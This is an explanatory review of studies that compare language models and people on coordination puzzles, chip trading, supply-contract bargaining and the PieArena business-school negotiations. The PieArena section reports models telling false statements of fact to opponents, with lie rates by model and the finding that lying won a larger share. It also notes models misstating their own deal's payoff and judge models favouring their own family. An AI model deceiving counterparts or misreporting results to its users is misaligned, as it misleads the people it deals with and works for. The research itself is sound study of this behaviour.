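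The design also allows a fair comparison of humans and GPT-5.2 within each role. When the matcher was human, human directors improved and GPT-5.2 got much worse. Human matchers again did better than GPT-5.2 when the director was human. The model's weakness therefore didn't come only from being paired with another model.

Not all of the decline reflects a failure to build common ground. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which is closer to an error in tracking the sequence. Reasoning may also matter more than Zeng and colleagues allow. They ran a few extra games between copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned on, and accuracy in round four was 92 per cent at the low and medium settings and 100 per cent at the high one. They saw no sign of common ground in these games because accuracy did not rise steadily, but scores that start above 90 per cent have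 little room to rise. With at most two games per setting, and one basket worth 8.3 percentage points, these results are inconclusive, but they suggest that the drop to 77 per cent may not occur when the same model uses reasoning.

Models have done better on other versions of the task. Zeng and colleagues cite one experiment in which pairs of models identified photographs almost as accurately as humans, and another in which human pairs and model pairs both improved with practice while mixed pairs did poorly.

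### Different conduct behind similar scores

Model groups can also match or beat human groups while working less dependably. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 human group chats with discussions between three agents on a classic logic puzzle. Players see some cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and decide which cards to turn over to test it. A player's score is the share of cards on which they make the right decision. The table shows groups of copies of one model.

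| Group | Score before discussion | Score after discussion | Groups that beat their best member's first answer (per cent) | Members who gave up a fully correct answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 0.71 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 26.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 49.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.69 | 0.76 | 22.7 | 51.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.81 | 0.86 | 9.7 | 12.2 |

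Groups of Qwen3-14B agents gained as much from discussion as groups of people did, but their members abandoned correct answers about three times as often. Overall, the agents followed the majority more than people did, settled on an answer sooner, and were less likely to bring up a card that only one of them had chosen. These habits cause trouble in a hidden-profile task, but they did less harm here because every member could see the whole puzzle. All four models are small and open, so larger models may behave differently.

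A group can also use what it knows by deferring to its best-informed member. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), groups of agents did worse than that member on exercises from research on human teams, even after being told who it was. Human teams did as well as their expert once they knew who it was, but in earlier studies rather than the same experiment.

The contrast in behavior also appears when players can't talk to each other. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which each player privately picks a number and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If three players learn that the total is 30 too high and each subtracts 30, the new total is 60 too low. The group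 does better if each player changes a little or some don't change.

People tended to correct too little and models too much. For an error of 30, the average human group changed its total by about 23 and the average model group by about 42. When told the size of the error, 19 per cent of the people in groups of ten or more kept the same number for a whole game, which made the total easier for the others to adjust. No model did this. Human groups also got faster over successive games, while most model groups did not.

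However, whether people did better than the models depended on the type of feedback. In groups of two or three, people needed 4.3 rounds on average when told the size of the error, compared with 5.0 for the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1. When told only "too high" or "too low", people needed 9.3 rounds and DeepSeek-V3.1 needed 6.7. The human results came from a 2011 study, and the models were already old by 2026.

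Model teams have a much clearer lead over human teams on tasks that don't depend on pooling private facts. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), model teams' ideas for solving six creative problems scored 0.297 on average, against 0.151 for ideas from 114 human teams. But single agents scored between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, so most of that lead came from individual models' ability to produce ideas rather than from teamwork.

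## Trading goods with private values

Unlike members of a hidden-profile group, who all want the same answer, traders each want their own profit, but they can get it only through a deal that someone else accepts. Qian, Zhu and colleagues built a small market to study this in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. People, language models and a purpose-built statistical program played it from the same starting positions. Players could not chat, so their offers and responses are a complete record of their behavior.

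### One trade in the chip game

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour in the game. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, so green works like money. Every other colour has a different value for each player, between $0.10 and $1.00, which only that player knows. The simplest version has green and red chips. Harder versions add blue, then purple.

Each of the three players makes one proposal in each of three rounds, for nine in all. A proposal offers some chips of one colour for some chips of another. The other two players decide privately and at the same time whether to accept, and if both accept, one is chosen at random to make the trade. Everyone can see the offers and how many chips each player holds, but players can only infer each other's values from the trades each one proposes, accepts and turns down.

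Suppose Ana values a red chip at $0.90, Ben at $0.20 and Cara at $0.50. Ana offers eight green chips for ten red ones.

| Player | Value received | Value given up | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $9.00 (10 red) | $4.00 (8 green) | $5.00 |
| Ben, if he accepts | $4.00 (8 green) | $2.00 (10 red) | $2.00 |
| Cara, if she accepts | $4.00 (8 green) | $5.00 (10 red) | −$1.00 |

Ben accepts and Cara declines. The trade creates a joint surplus of $7.00, all of it from moving ten red chips from Ben, who values them at $0.20 each, to Ana, who values them at $0.90. The number of green chips Ana gives in return affects only how the two split that surplus. If she had offered five, she would have gained $6.50 and Ben $0.50.

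### The best total a group could reach

An organiser who knew everybody's values could work out the best way to redistribute the chips. Let *v*(*i*, *g*) be the value of a chip of colour *g* to player *i*, *a*₀(*i*, *g*) the number of such chips the player starts with, and *a*(*i*, *g*) the number the player ends with. The organiser chooses the final holdings that

maximise Σ*ᵢ* Σ*g* *v*(*i*, *g*) × *a*(*i*, *g*)

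on three conditions:

- the number of chips of each colour stays the same, so Σ*ᵢ* *a*(*i*, *g*) = Σ*ᵢ* *a*₀(*i*, *g*) for every colour;
- no player ends up worse off, so Σ*g* *v*(*i*, *g*) × *a*(*i*, *g*) ≥ Σ*g* *v*(*i*, *g*) × *a*₀(*i*, *g*) for every player; and
- nobody holds a negative number of chips.

A group's score is the surplus it created divided by the surplus in this best case.

In the example, Ana values red chips the most, so giving her all of them would create the largest surplus, $11.00. But she has only ten green chips to trade and would need at least fourteen: four for Ben's ten red chips and ten for Cara's. The best she can do without leaving anyone worse off is to trade four green chips for all of Ben's red chips and the other six for six of Cara's. That creates a surplus of $7.00 + $2.40 = $9.40.

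Ana's trade with Ben captures $7.00 out of $9.40, or about 74 per cent. It also uses eight of her green chips, leaving her with two. She can trade those for at most two red chips from Cara, which would bring the group to $7.80, or 83 per cent. By trading so generously with Ben, Ana has reduced what the group can still achieve.

No group should expect to score 100 per cent, because the organiser knows all the values and ignores the limit of nine proposals. Qian and colleagues also cite a 1983 result by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that when values are private, no set of trading rules can guarantee the best total while giving everyone a reason to be truthful.

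### How the Bayesian agent chooses an offer

The statistical program is a Bayesian agent, which means that it holds beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in. Before each proposal it considers the possible trades and calculates

expected gain = own surplus from the trade × probability that at least one other player would accept

It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. To estimate the probability, it assumes that a player accepts any trade that brings a gain, however small.

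Suppose the agent is playing as Ana and has no information yet, so that every value from $0.10 to $1.00 seems equally likely for the other two. These are some of its options for buying ten red chips:

| Green chips offered | Ana's surplus | Others accept if they value red below | Chance that at least one accepts | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.50 | $0.25 | 31% | $1.99 |
| 8 | $5.00 | $0.40 | 56% | $2.78 |
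| 9 | $4.50 | $0.45 | 63% | $2.82 |
| 10 | $4.00 | $0.50 | 69% | $2.77 |

The agent offers nine. If Ben accepts, the other players rule out every value of $0.45 or more for him, because he would not have sold at that price. They also infer that Ana values red above $0.45, since she would otherwise lose on the trade. If nobody accepts, Ana rules out the lower values for both other players. After each response, the agents rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one and use these revised beliefs for the next proposal.

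### People and models in the same 144 games

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States through Prolific and put them in groups of three. Each group played two games with the same number of colours, and 24 groups played each version, for a total of 144 games. Participants received $4 plus the surplus they earned, for an average of $12.24, so a bad trade reduced their pay.

Groups of three agents of the same type (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Bayesian) then replayed every game with the same private values. The two language models, both from 2024, also played with a "refined" scaffold, in which the model suggested three trades and then chose one in a separate step. The table gives the average share of the best possible surplus.

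| Players | Two colours (per cent) | Three colours (per cent) | Four colours (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 62 | 54 |
| GPT-4o, refined | 68 | 64 | 58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined | 45 | 43 | 33 |
| Bayesian agents | 74 | 80 | 73 |

GPT-4o with the simple prompt did not differ significantly from people in any version, but this does not show that they were equally good. With three colours, given the uncertainty in the two averages, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points in people's favour to about 13 in GPT-4o's. With three and four colours, Gemini did significantly worse than people.

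The Bayesian agents did significantly better than people with three and four colours but not with two. The significance tests compare dollars, not percentages, which is why a gap of 14 percentage points can fall short of significance. The agents' advantage probably grew because extra colours add possible trades, and a program can evaluate all of them while a person has to pick from the few that come to mind. A player making the first proposal has about 37 sensible trades to choose from with two colours, 121 with three and 251 with four.

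Refinement didn't significantly improve either model in any version, and it significantly lowered Gemini's surplus with four colours. The refined GPT-4o significantly outperformed people with three colours, but one such result among so many comparisons is weak evidence.

### Similar totals from different offers

GPT-4o and people created about the same surplus but made very different offers. This table covers the three-colour game, and the patterns with two and four colours were similar.

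| Players | Proposer's average gain, accepted offers | Proposer's average gain if accepted, rejected offers | Chips given per chip received, accepted offers (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $1.21 | $1.83 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | $0.44 | $0.35 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $0.33 | $0.53 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian agents | $3.17 | $3.39 | 0.9 |

On accepted trades that it proposed, GPT-4o gained about a third as much as human proposers did. The groups' totals could still be similar because other players rejected few of GPT-4o's offers, and because a trade that gives the proposer little may give the other side a lot. In a group of three copies of GPT-4o, a player who gives away surplus when proposing gets some back when the others propose. No group mixed people with agents, so GPT-4o never faced people who might accept its generous offers without making similar ones.

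The Bayesian agents had the most offers rejected but still gained the most. A rejection uses up one proposal but reveals something about the other players' values, and the agents' accepted trades were worth far more to the proposer than people's were. The agents were also helped by their partners, because they assume that others will accept any gain, and the other two agents in the game did. A person might turn down a small gain in the hope of a better offer, and then the agent's predictions would be wrong. Qian and colleagues expect this style to do worse where people have to deal with each other again.

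People tended to ask for about as many chips as they gave. Qian and colleagues attribute this to fairness, but equal numbers of chips can differ in value. If Ana swaps ten green chips for ten red ones, she gains $4.00, while Ben would gain $3.00 and Cara would gain nothing. The participants' descriptions of their own strategies don't establish whether fairness was the motive either. Of these descriptions, 112 were about making a profit and 56 about collaborating. On a scale from 1 (competitive) to 10 (collaborative), participants rated themselves between 5 and 6 on average.

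An even swap is also the easiest offer to think of. Qian and colleagues tried two smaller and newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, and found that about 90 per cent of their offers swapped exactly one chip for one other. They suggested that the cause here was laziness, not fairness. The habit kept the totals low, because nine one-for-one swaps can move at most nine chips in each direction, whereas the best outcome in Ana's game moves sixteen red ones. The main comparison excludes both models because they failed at basic profitable trading.

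### Generosity or bad arithmetic?

Qian and colleagues describe the language models as conciliatory and suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made them so. The models had instructions to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, but many of their proposals lost money. With two colours, Gemini lost an average of $0.31 on each offer that another player accepted. Giving way on purpose would have meant ignoring the instructions, so at least some of these offers were probably mistakes.

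When a human participant typed in a proposal, the screen showed what their chips would be worth after the trade. A model received the equivalent figure only when it was deciding whether to accept an offer. When it made an offer, it had to work out the figure itself by multiplying the quantities by its values and subtracting. Part of what looks like a difference in bargaining style may therefore come from this difference in help with arithmetic. Giving the proposing model the same figure would test this and take almost no extra work.

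Some errors came from not looking ahead. Qian and colleagues reviewed the games to find decisions that had left a player worse off than an available alternative. In one game, a player accepted the first offer and then lacked the chips to take a better one on the next turn. The player's chips were then worth $10.80, instead of the $11.00 they would have been worth after waiting. This happened slightly more often to the language models than to the other players. Language models and people both made more proposals and accepted more trades that looked like mistakes in hindsight than the Bayesian agents did.

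### Are models readier to agree on supply contracts?

In supply contract negotiations, the two sides bargain over both how much to trade and how to split the profit. *Talking terms* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models and people negotiate these contracts. The models were more inclined to agree, which made the bargaining more efficient but may also have made the split less equal. This is consistent with the results for the GPT-4o groups in the chip game.

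Other models have rejected offers too often. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran a 2008 human experiment with 11 language models. A manufacturer proposes a contract, and a retailer accepts or rejects it. One version of the contract states a fixed fee and a price per unit, while the other includes the fee in a unit price that falls with quantity. With a fee of 30 and a unit price of 5, ten units cost 80, which the second version presents as 8 each. People rejected the version with a separate fee more often, apparently because the fee stood out. Several of the models failed to match the human results, mainly because they rejected too many contracts as the retailer.

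Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine more recent models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between models. In each negotiation, a buyer who knew whether demand was high or low bargained with a seller who didn't, and they took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment. The models reached a deal in 98.9 per cent of the negotiations and captured 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus, before counting the cost of delay.

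The models took 2.98 rounds on average to reach a deal, compared with 1.25 for players who bargain as economic theory prescribes. In most of the experiment, the surplus shrank with every round. If it shrinks by a tenth each round, a deal worth 100 in the first round is worth 81 in the third. The models lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the best possible surplus to such delay, depending on how fast the surplus shrank.

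The strongest models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and reached better contracts (98.9 per cent of the best surplus against 91.0). Liang and Xu conclude that capable models work towards good terms by making and rejecting offers instead of settling for a rough first offer. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't mean that a model gives way easily. The number of rounds is a crude measure of toughness, since it doesn't show how far each offer moved. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) propose fitting a curve to each side's offers to measure the timing and rigidity of its concessions, and they designed a comparison of human negotiators with four models on that basis.

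The contracts are a clearer example of models reaching similar totals through different conduct. The strongest models from all three companies achieved between 97.4 and 99.9 per cent of the largest possible surplus, whichever side made the first offer and whether demand was high or low. But when models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models.

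These differences affected how models from different companies divided the surplus. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27 per cent when it sold to a rival company's model, although it was as good as the others at creating surplus. A firm that chose a negotiator by total surplus alone would have missed this weakness. When Liang and Xu removed written messages and left only numerical offers, as in the chip game, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent. The chip game may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models would divide a surplus in conversation.

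### Knowing when to walk away

*Haggling with a bot*, a 2026 working paper by Yang Chen and Rihuan Huang, tests a pairing missing from the chip game, with human retailers negotiating supply contracts with suppliers run by a language model. The paper reports that the model suppliers reproduced many of the patterns seen when two people bargain, but behaved stably only when the researchers told them the lowest profit to accept. This points to a weakness distinct from a general wish to please. A supplier with no firm idea of its fallback value can't tell a worthwhile concession from one that turns the deal into a loss.

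Agents in other markets have also struggled to stay out of bad trades. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares markets of LLM agents with a 2011 human experiment that used the same rules, in which expert sellers know more than their customers. Human sellers took part only about 50 to 60 per cent of the time. LLM sellers told to value efficiency often traded at a loss when they could have stayed out and earned zero. They may have been following those instructions, because a seller's loss can be a customer's gain. But efficiency can't explain why, in one version, customers told to look after themselves also kept going back to sellers when they would have earned more by staying away.

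Newer models seem to have overcome the simplest form of this problem. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment, which include GPT-4o-mini, accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, even though their prompts prohibited this. The middle group did so in 0.6 per cent and the strongest never did. The strongest models showed that they can apply a limit, but the experiment did not test whether they can work one out from a company's accounts, because the prompts gave both sides the formula for their profit.

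How hard an agent bargains also depends on what its user tells it. Among four factors that Liang and Xu compared, the cost of delay stated in the prompts accounted for 90 per cent of the explained differences in the buyer's share. The strength of the model, the level of demand and who made the first offer accounted for the other 10 per cent. In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose varying an agent's warmth and dominance separately, in small steps, to find out which combination works best. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether people react to such traits in an AI as they would in another person. In the chip game, GPT-4o was told to make as much money as possible but not how tough to be, so its small gains show only how hard it bargained by default.

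## Business-school negotiations: PieArena

Business schools teach bargaining through exercises in which two students receive different private instructions and try to agree on a contract. For PieArena, published in February 2026, Zhu and colleagues adapted several of these exercises to test language models and students who had just taken a negotiation course at an elite American business school. Unlike the traders in the chip game, the negotiators could talk, so they could persuade and bluff as well as make offers.

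Each side has a private formula for calculating its payoff from any contract, and a private fallback value. The two sides exchange messages for up to six rounds. If they agree, both submit the terms in a fixed format and software calculates the payoffs.

Some of the exercises are about a single price. In one, a homeowner haggles with a contractor over a job, and in another, two people negotiate the sale of a small property. Other exercises involve several issues, such as one where a recruiter and a candidate have to settle the salary, bonus, start date, location, assignment and benefits. The two sides care about these to different degrees, so they can trade one for another.

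In one exercise, an inventor is licensing an invention to a firm and is more optimistic than the firm that regulators will approve it. Both can gain from this disagreement. Suppose the firm puts the chance of approval at 10 per cent and the inventor puts it at 60. The firm would then expect a $10 million bonus, payable only on approval, to cost $1 million on average, while the inventor would expect it to bring in $6 million. Both sides therefore prefer a contract with a larger bonus and a somewhat smaller payment up front.

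In the last exercise the right result is no deal, because the buyer of a site wants complete freedom to use it and the seller will sell only if its present use continues. Zhu and colleagues used this exercise to screen the models. Of 232 that responded reliably, 149 walked away in all six trial runs. Only 20 of those then completed a job negotiation without error six times out of six. Zhu and colleagues dropped unstable models and near-duplicates and added some newer releases, which left them with 13 models. The results therefore describe models chosen partly because they could finish such exercises.

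### Joint value in a job negotiation

Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of students negotiate one of the job offers, and had each model negotiate it with a copy of itself 20 times. The averages below are shares of the largest possible joint surplus, so 1 is a perfect score. They cover only the talks that ended in a valid deal.

| Pair | Average without scaffold | Average with scaffold | Deals out of 20, without and with |
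|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 19, 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.953 | 0.948 | 20, 18 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 0.962 | 19, 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 | 18, 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 | 19, 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 | 20, 12 |

Without a scaffold, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 did significantly better than the students, and six other models did significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the six, although it was one of the strongest models of its time. Its scores barely varied between negotiations, which suggests that it kept missing the same trades.

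### What the scaffold adds

The scaffold consists of two private steps before each message. First, the model updates its notes on the negotiation, which list each side's latest offer, the best package the other side has proposed so far, and how much the other side seems to care about each issue. For each priority, the model has to mark whether the other side stated it or the model is guessing. The model then uses the notes to write a plan with a goal for the round, tactics and a package to propose.

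Suppose a recruiter has twice refused to discuss a later start date but conceded three days of holiday without complaint. The notes would list the start date as a high priority for the recruiter and holiday as a low one. The plan might then be to accept the early start in return for more holiday, which matters less to the recruiter. The planning instructions also tell the model to resist if the other side tries to go back on its best offer.

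With the scaffold, no model did significantly worse than the students. Six of the 13 improved significantly on their earlier results, including Claude Opus 4.5, while GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 hardly changed. One reason is that a model already capturing 96 per cent of the possible surplus can gain only four more points. Stronger models may also infer the other side's priorities without being told to. All the models ran on their default reasoning settings, so for some of them the scaffold may have substituted for private reasoning that others already did.

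Zhu and colleagues tested the note-taking step separately on 12 models. Three improved significantly with notes alone, and six with notes and a plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception, improving significantly with notes alone but not with both steps.

The scaffold looks less helpful when failed negotiations are counted. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a valid deal in all 20 of its negotiations without the scaffold and in only 12 with it. If each failure scores zero, the scaffold lowers Gemini's average from 0.75 to 0.52 and Grok-3's from 0.81 to 0.72, but still raises Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.76 to 0.90. Some of these failures may be clerical, because a deal was valid only if both sides submitted exactly the same terms, but a company trying to hire someone would still have no contract.

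A scaffold may also matter less than the choice of model. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents running on Claude models traded books on behalf of the company's employees. Anthropic then reran the market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the model affected the results more than the instructions did.

### Ranking the models by the share they win

Zhu and colleagues also had the 13 models negotiate with one another in cross-play. They used three exercises and had every model play both roles against every other. To turn the results into a ranking, they fitted a statistical model that gives each language model a skill score and predicts how any two will divide the surplus. For a negotiation between A and B, it adds up

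*d* = skill of A − skill of B + effect of A's role + effect of who speaks first

and converts the sum into a share:

A's expected share = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵈ)

If *d* is 0, the expected share is one half. If A's skill is 0.5 higher than B's and nothing else matters, A's expected share is 1 / (1 + 0.607), or about 62 per cent. A skill gap of 0.5 is roughly the gap between GPT-5, which came first overall with 0.22, and OpenAI's older o4-mini, which came twelfth with −0.28.

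Actual shares vary around the expected share. The ranking model describes this variation with a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1, and the spread depends on the exercise. Between equally skilled AI models, the standard deviation is about 14 percentage points when they haggle over a contractor's price and about 28 when they negotiate a job offer, so a single job negotiation is weak evidence of which model is better.

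Simpler rankings record only who won, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a 90–10 split. Predictions were more accurate when they used the actual shares and accounted for roles and speaking order. On negotiations not used for fitting, their average error was 13.8 percentage points, compared with 16.5 for a ranking based on wins and losses.

Speaking first was a slight disadvantage in price haggling, where the expected result for a model that did so was 46 per cent against an equally skilled opponent. The role had a much larger effect. One side of the contractor exercise had an advantage of 0.47, which raised a model's expected result against an equal to about 62 per cent.

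Rankings also depended on the exercise. Without a scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the exercises with several issues and eleventh in price haggling. It won the largest shares in the former even though two copies of it had created little value in that kind of negotiation, so being good at claiming value didn't make it good at creating value. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 led the price haggling with 0.46, while its successor GPT-5.2 scored 0.10.

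### Students against GPT-5 on a property price

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was also the model the students faced. In the last class of the course, students sold a small property to it through a chat window. The seller's lowest acceptable price was $200,000 below the buyer's highest, so the two sides had $200,000 to divide.

Of 89 negotiations, 82 ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues drew 68 of those at random so that GPT-5 used the scaffold in half and spoke first in half. On average, the students took $79,449, or 39.7 per cent of the surplus, and GPT-5 took the other 60.3 per cent. Leaving out the failed negotiations doesn't affect who was ahead, because neither side gained anything from them.

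GPT-5 took 58.1 per cent without the scaffold and 62.4 per cent with it. Both results were significantly better than the students', so the scaffold doesn't explain GPT-5's lead. The difference between GPT-5's two results could easily be due to chance.

The role might explain the result, because every student was a seller and GPT-5 was always the buyer. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of being a student from the effect of being a seller. No students negotiated the property sale with each other, so the study doesn't show what a student seller gets from a student buyer. The study's 167 sessions with human participants were the 23 between pairs of students in the job exercise, these 89 in the property sale, and 55 in another job exercise.

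If the roles in the property sale were as unequal as those in the contractor exercise and the buyer had the better one, a seller exactly as skilled as GPT-5 would expect 38 per cent. That is slightly less than the students got, so GPT-5's lead would come entirely from its role. If the seller had the better role instead, an equally skilled student would have taken 62 per cent, and GPT-5 would be far stronger than the result suggests. The experiment doesn't rule out either possibility. It shows that students got a smaller share than GPT-5 when they sold to it, but not that GPT-5 is the better negotiator.

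### Students against GPT-5 on a job offer

The second comparison avoids this problem. In a take-home assignment after the course, students negotiated a job offer with GPT-5 in randomly assigned roles as recruiter or candidate. The main analysis covers 40 of the 51 completed deals, with 20 students in each role. This balance cancels out any advantage of a role, so two equally skilled groups would each average half the surplus. Comparing shares therefore does not require a separate set of student pairs, though comparing how much value the pairs created still would.

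The students averaged 53.8 per cent, with a plausible range of 44.5 to 62.9, and GPT-5 averaged 46.2 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues calculate that the data are about three times as likely if the two sides are equally good as if they differ. They claim only that there is no sign of a medium or large difference, and 40 negotiations are too few to support a stronger claim.

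This was a good result for the students, because GPT-5 used its scaffold throughout and, with it, had ranked first among the 13 models on the same exercise. But it's hard to say why the students did better than in the property sale. They had been taught how to trade across several issues just before the assignment. Zhu and colleagues designed the study to test whether such coaching helps, but no uncoached group did the assignment. The students also worked at home instead of in class, on a different task, and half of them no longer had the role that the seller's position may have made difficult.

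### What the students knew and what they stood to gain

The students knew they were negotiating with an AI, and some may have bargained differently than they would have with a person, for instance by pushing harder because there was nobody to offend. The invitation was for an optional exercise "with AI Partner", and students could write a short reflection on some reading instead. Those who took part may therefore have been more curious about AI, or more confident with it, than their classmates.

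The students received credit for taking part, individual feedback, and a chance to win $200 in a lottery for completed deals. Neither the prize nor the chance of winning depended on how good the deal was, so the lottery gave students no reason to hold out for better terms. In the chip game, by contrast, participants kept the surplus they earned. Zhu and colleagues reply that the students also had to write an analysis of their own performance, and cite a 1999 review of 74 experiments, which found that the size of financial rewards made little difference to average behaviour in bargaining. That lessens the worry, but an incentive to close a deal at any price could still have lowered the students' share of the property sale.

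The LessWrong post *PieArena: Language Agents Negotiating Against Yale MBAs* goes further than the data in claiming that agents outperform trained Yale MBAs. Only 28 of the 68 students in the property analysis reported being in an MBA programme. Another 24 were in other business programmes, 9 were outside business, and 7 gave no answer. In the job analysis, where 18 of the 40 were MBA students, the agent didn't outperform them.

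The participants were nevertheless better prepared than most people recruited for studies online. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which students with some negotiation training did better than untrained students, and professional negotiators did not significantly outperform the trained ones. The average person selling a flat would probably find GPT-5 at least as hard to negotiate with as these students did.

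### Lies, arithmetic and reputation

Zhu and colleagues also examined the models' conduct in cross-play. They did not publish the same measurements for the students, so these results compare models only with one another.

GPT-5 judged lying by reading each transcript together with both sides' private instructions and listing the false statements of fact. Misstating one's own fallback value counts as a lie, and so does claiming that "my boss" has ruled something out if the instructions mention no boss. A vague claim that the budget is tight does not count. GPT-5.2 rated each negotiator's reputation, meaning how suitable they would be for repeat business, on honesty, reliability, fair dealing, collaboration and manners. Of these measures, only arithmetic needed no judge. At the end of the exercises with several issues, each model had to state what the deal was worth to it, and software checked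 the sum.

These are the results without a scaffold.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Own payoff stated correctly (per cent) | Reputation (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40 | 94.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 100.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 99.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok-3 | 16 | 15.3 | 59.1 |
| Grok-4 | 11 | 93.5 | 61.2 |

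Most models lied more when they negotiated only a price than when they negotiated several issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 23 lies per 100 messages with several issues to 50 with only a price, and o4-mini went from 6 to 47. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a negotiator who can't offer a trade has little to rely on except claims about costs, deadlines and rival quotes, which the other side can't check. Gemini 3 Pro lied less when it negotiated only a price, with 24 lies per 100 messages compared with 48 when there were several issues.

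Two people independently scored 96 of the transcripts. GPT-5's lie counts had a correlation of 0.76 with their average, while the two people's counts had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. GPT-5 is therefore about as good a judge of lying as can be expected, given how much people disagree. GPT-5 also judged its own negotiations, but in a test with eight judge models, OpenAI's models counted slightly more lies by their own family than other judges did. On reputation, they favoured their own family by about one point out of 100. That bias is small, but the gaps at the top of the table are also small, with GPT-5.2 only 0.7 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro.

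In 3,270 deals over several issues in which both sides gained, Zhu and colleagues found that a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus. Differences that large were unusual, and a typical one (one standard deviation, or 0.58 lies per message) was associated with a gain of 1.9 points. The analysis controlled for which two models were negotiating, so the result isn't simply due to better negotiators lying more.

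Reputation had the opposite relation to the share won. A side rated 10 points higher for reputation than its opponent took about 2.3 percentage points less. The judge rated reputation from the same transcript and was told to mark down one-sided demands, so a negotiator who pressed hard would tend to get both a larger share and a lower rating. The result therefore doesn't show that a good reputation reduces a negotiator's share. The exercises also ended after one deal, so a bad reputation couldn't affect later negotiations.

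The analysis also leaves out failed talks, so it misses any lie or threat that drove the other side away and lost the whole surplus. The results were different in a much larger competition described by MIT Sloan, in which Vaccaro, Curhan and colleagues invited people from more than 40 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents. Across more than 180,000 negotiations, warm agents tended to get better results, and aggressive ones ended up without a deal more often.

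Arithmetic errors had no measurable effect on the share a model won. GPT-4.1 stated its own payoff correctly just 5 per cent of the time, but it accepted a deal worse than its fallback value in only about 2 per cent of cases. A negotiator can apparently tell a good package from a bad one without calculating its exact value. The errors would matter more to a user who relied on the agent's report of what the deal was worth. The scaffold made some models' reports less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 80 to 57 per cent, perhaps because the notes and plans gave it more text to keep track of.

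### The Yale analysis of 15,000 negotiations

On 5 December 2026, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) relayed an item from Yale University about bargaining among five leading AI models. The item named neither the models nor the winner. The research is almost certainly *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which appeared in April. Several of its authors work at Yale, and it reports exactly 15,000 negotiations among five models. No people took part, so the analysis can't show how the models compare with human negotiators. The models date from 2025, and newer ones had replaced them by the time of the announcement.

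The experiment is still useful because each of the five models bought from and sold to every model, including a copy of itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, such as second-hand goods from Craigslist. The buyer's limit was above the seller's for 400 products, so a deal made sense, and below it for the other 200, where the right result was no sale. The seller opened with a list price, and the two then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. They could chat freely, but they made binding offers through a separate command, so nobody had to interpret the transcript to know what they had agreed.

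The table gives each model's average share of the surplus in negotiations where a deal made sense, first for completed deals only and then with failed talks counted as zero.

| Model | Buyer's share, deals only (per cent) | Buyer's share, all talks (per cent) | Seller's share, deals only (per cent) | Seller's share, all talks (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.2 | 46.3 | 77.0 | 73.6 |
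| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 43.4 | 72.6 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 45.7 |
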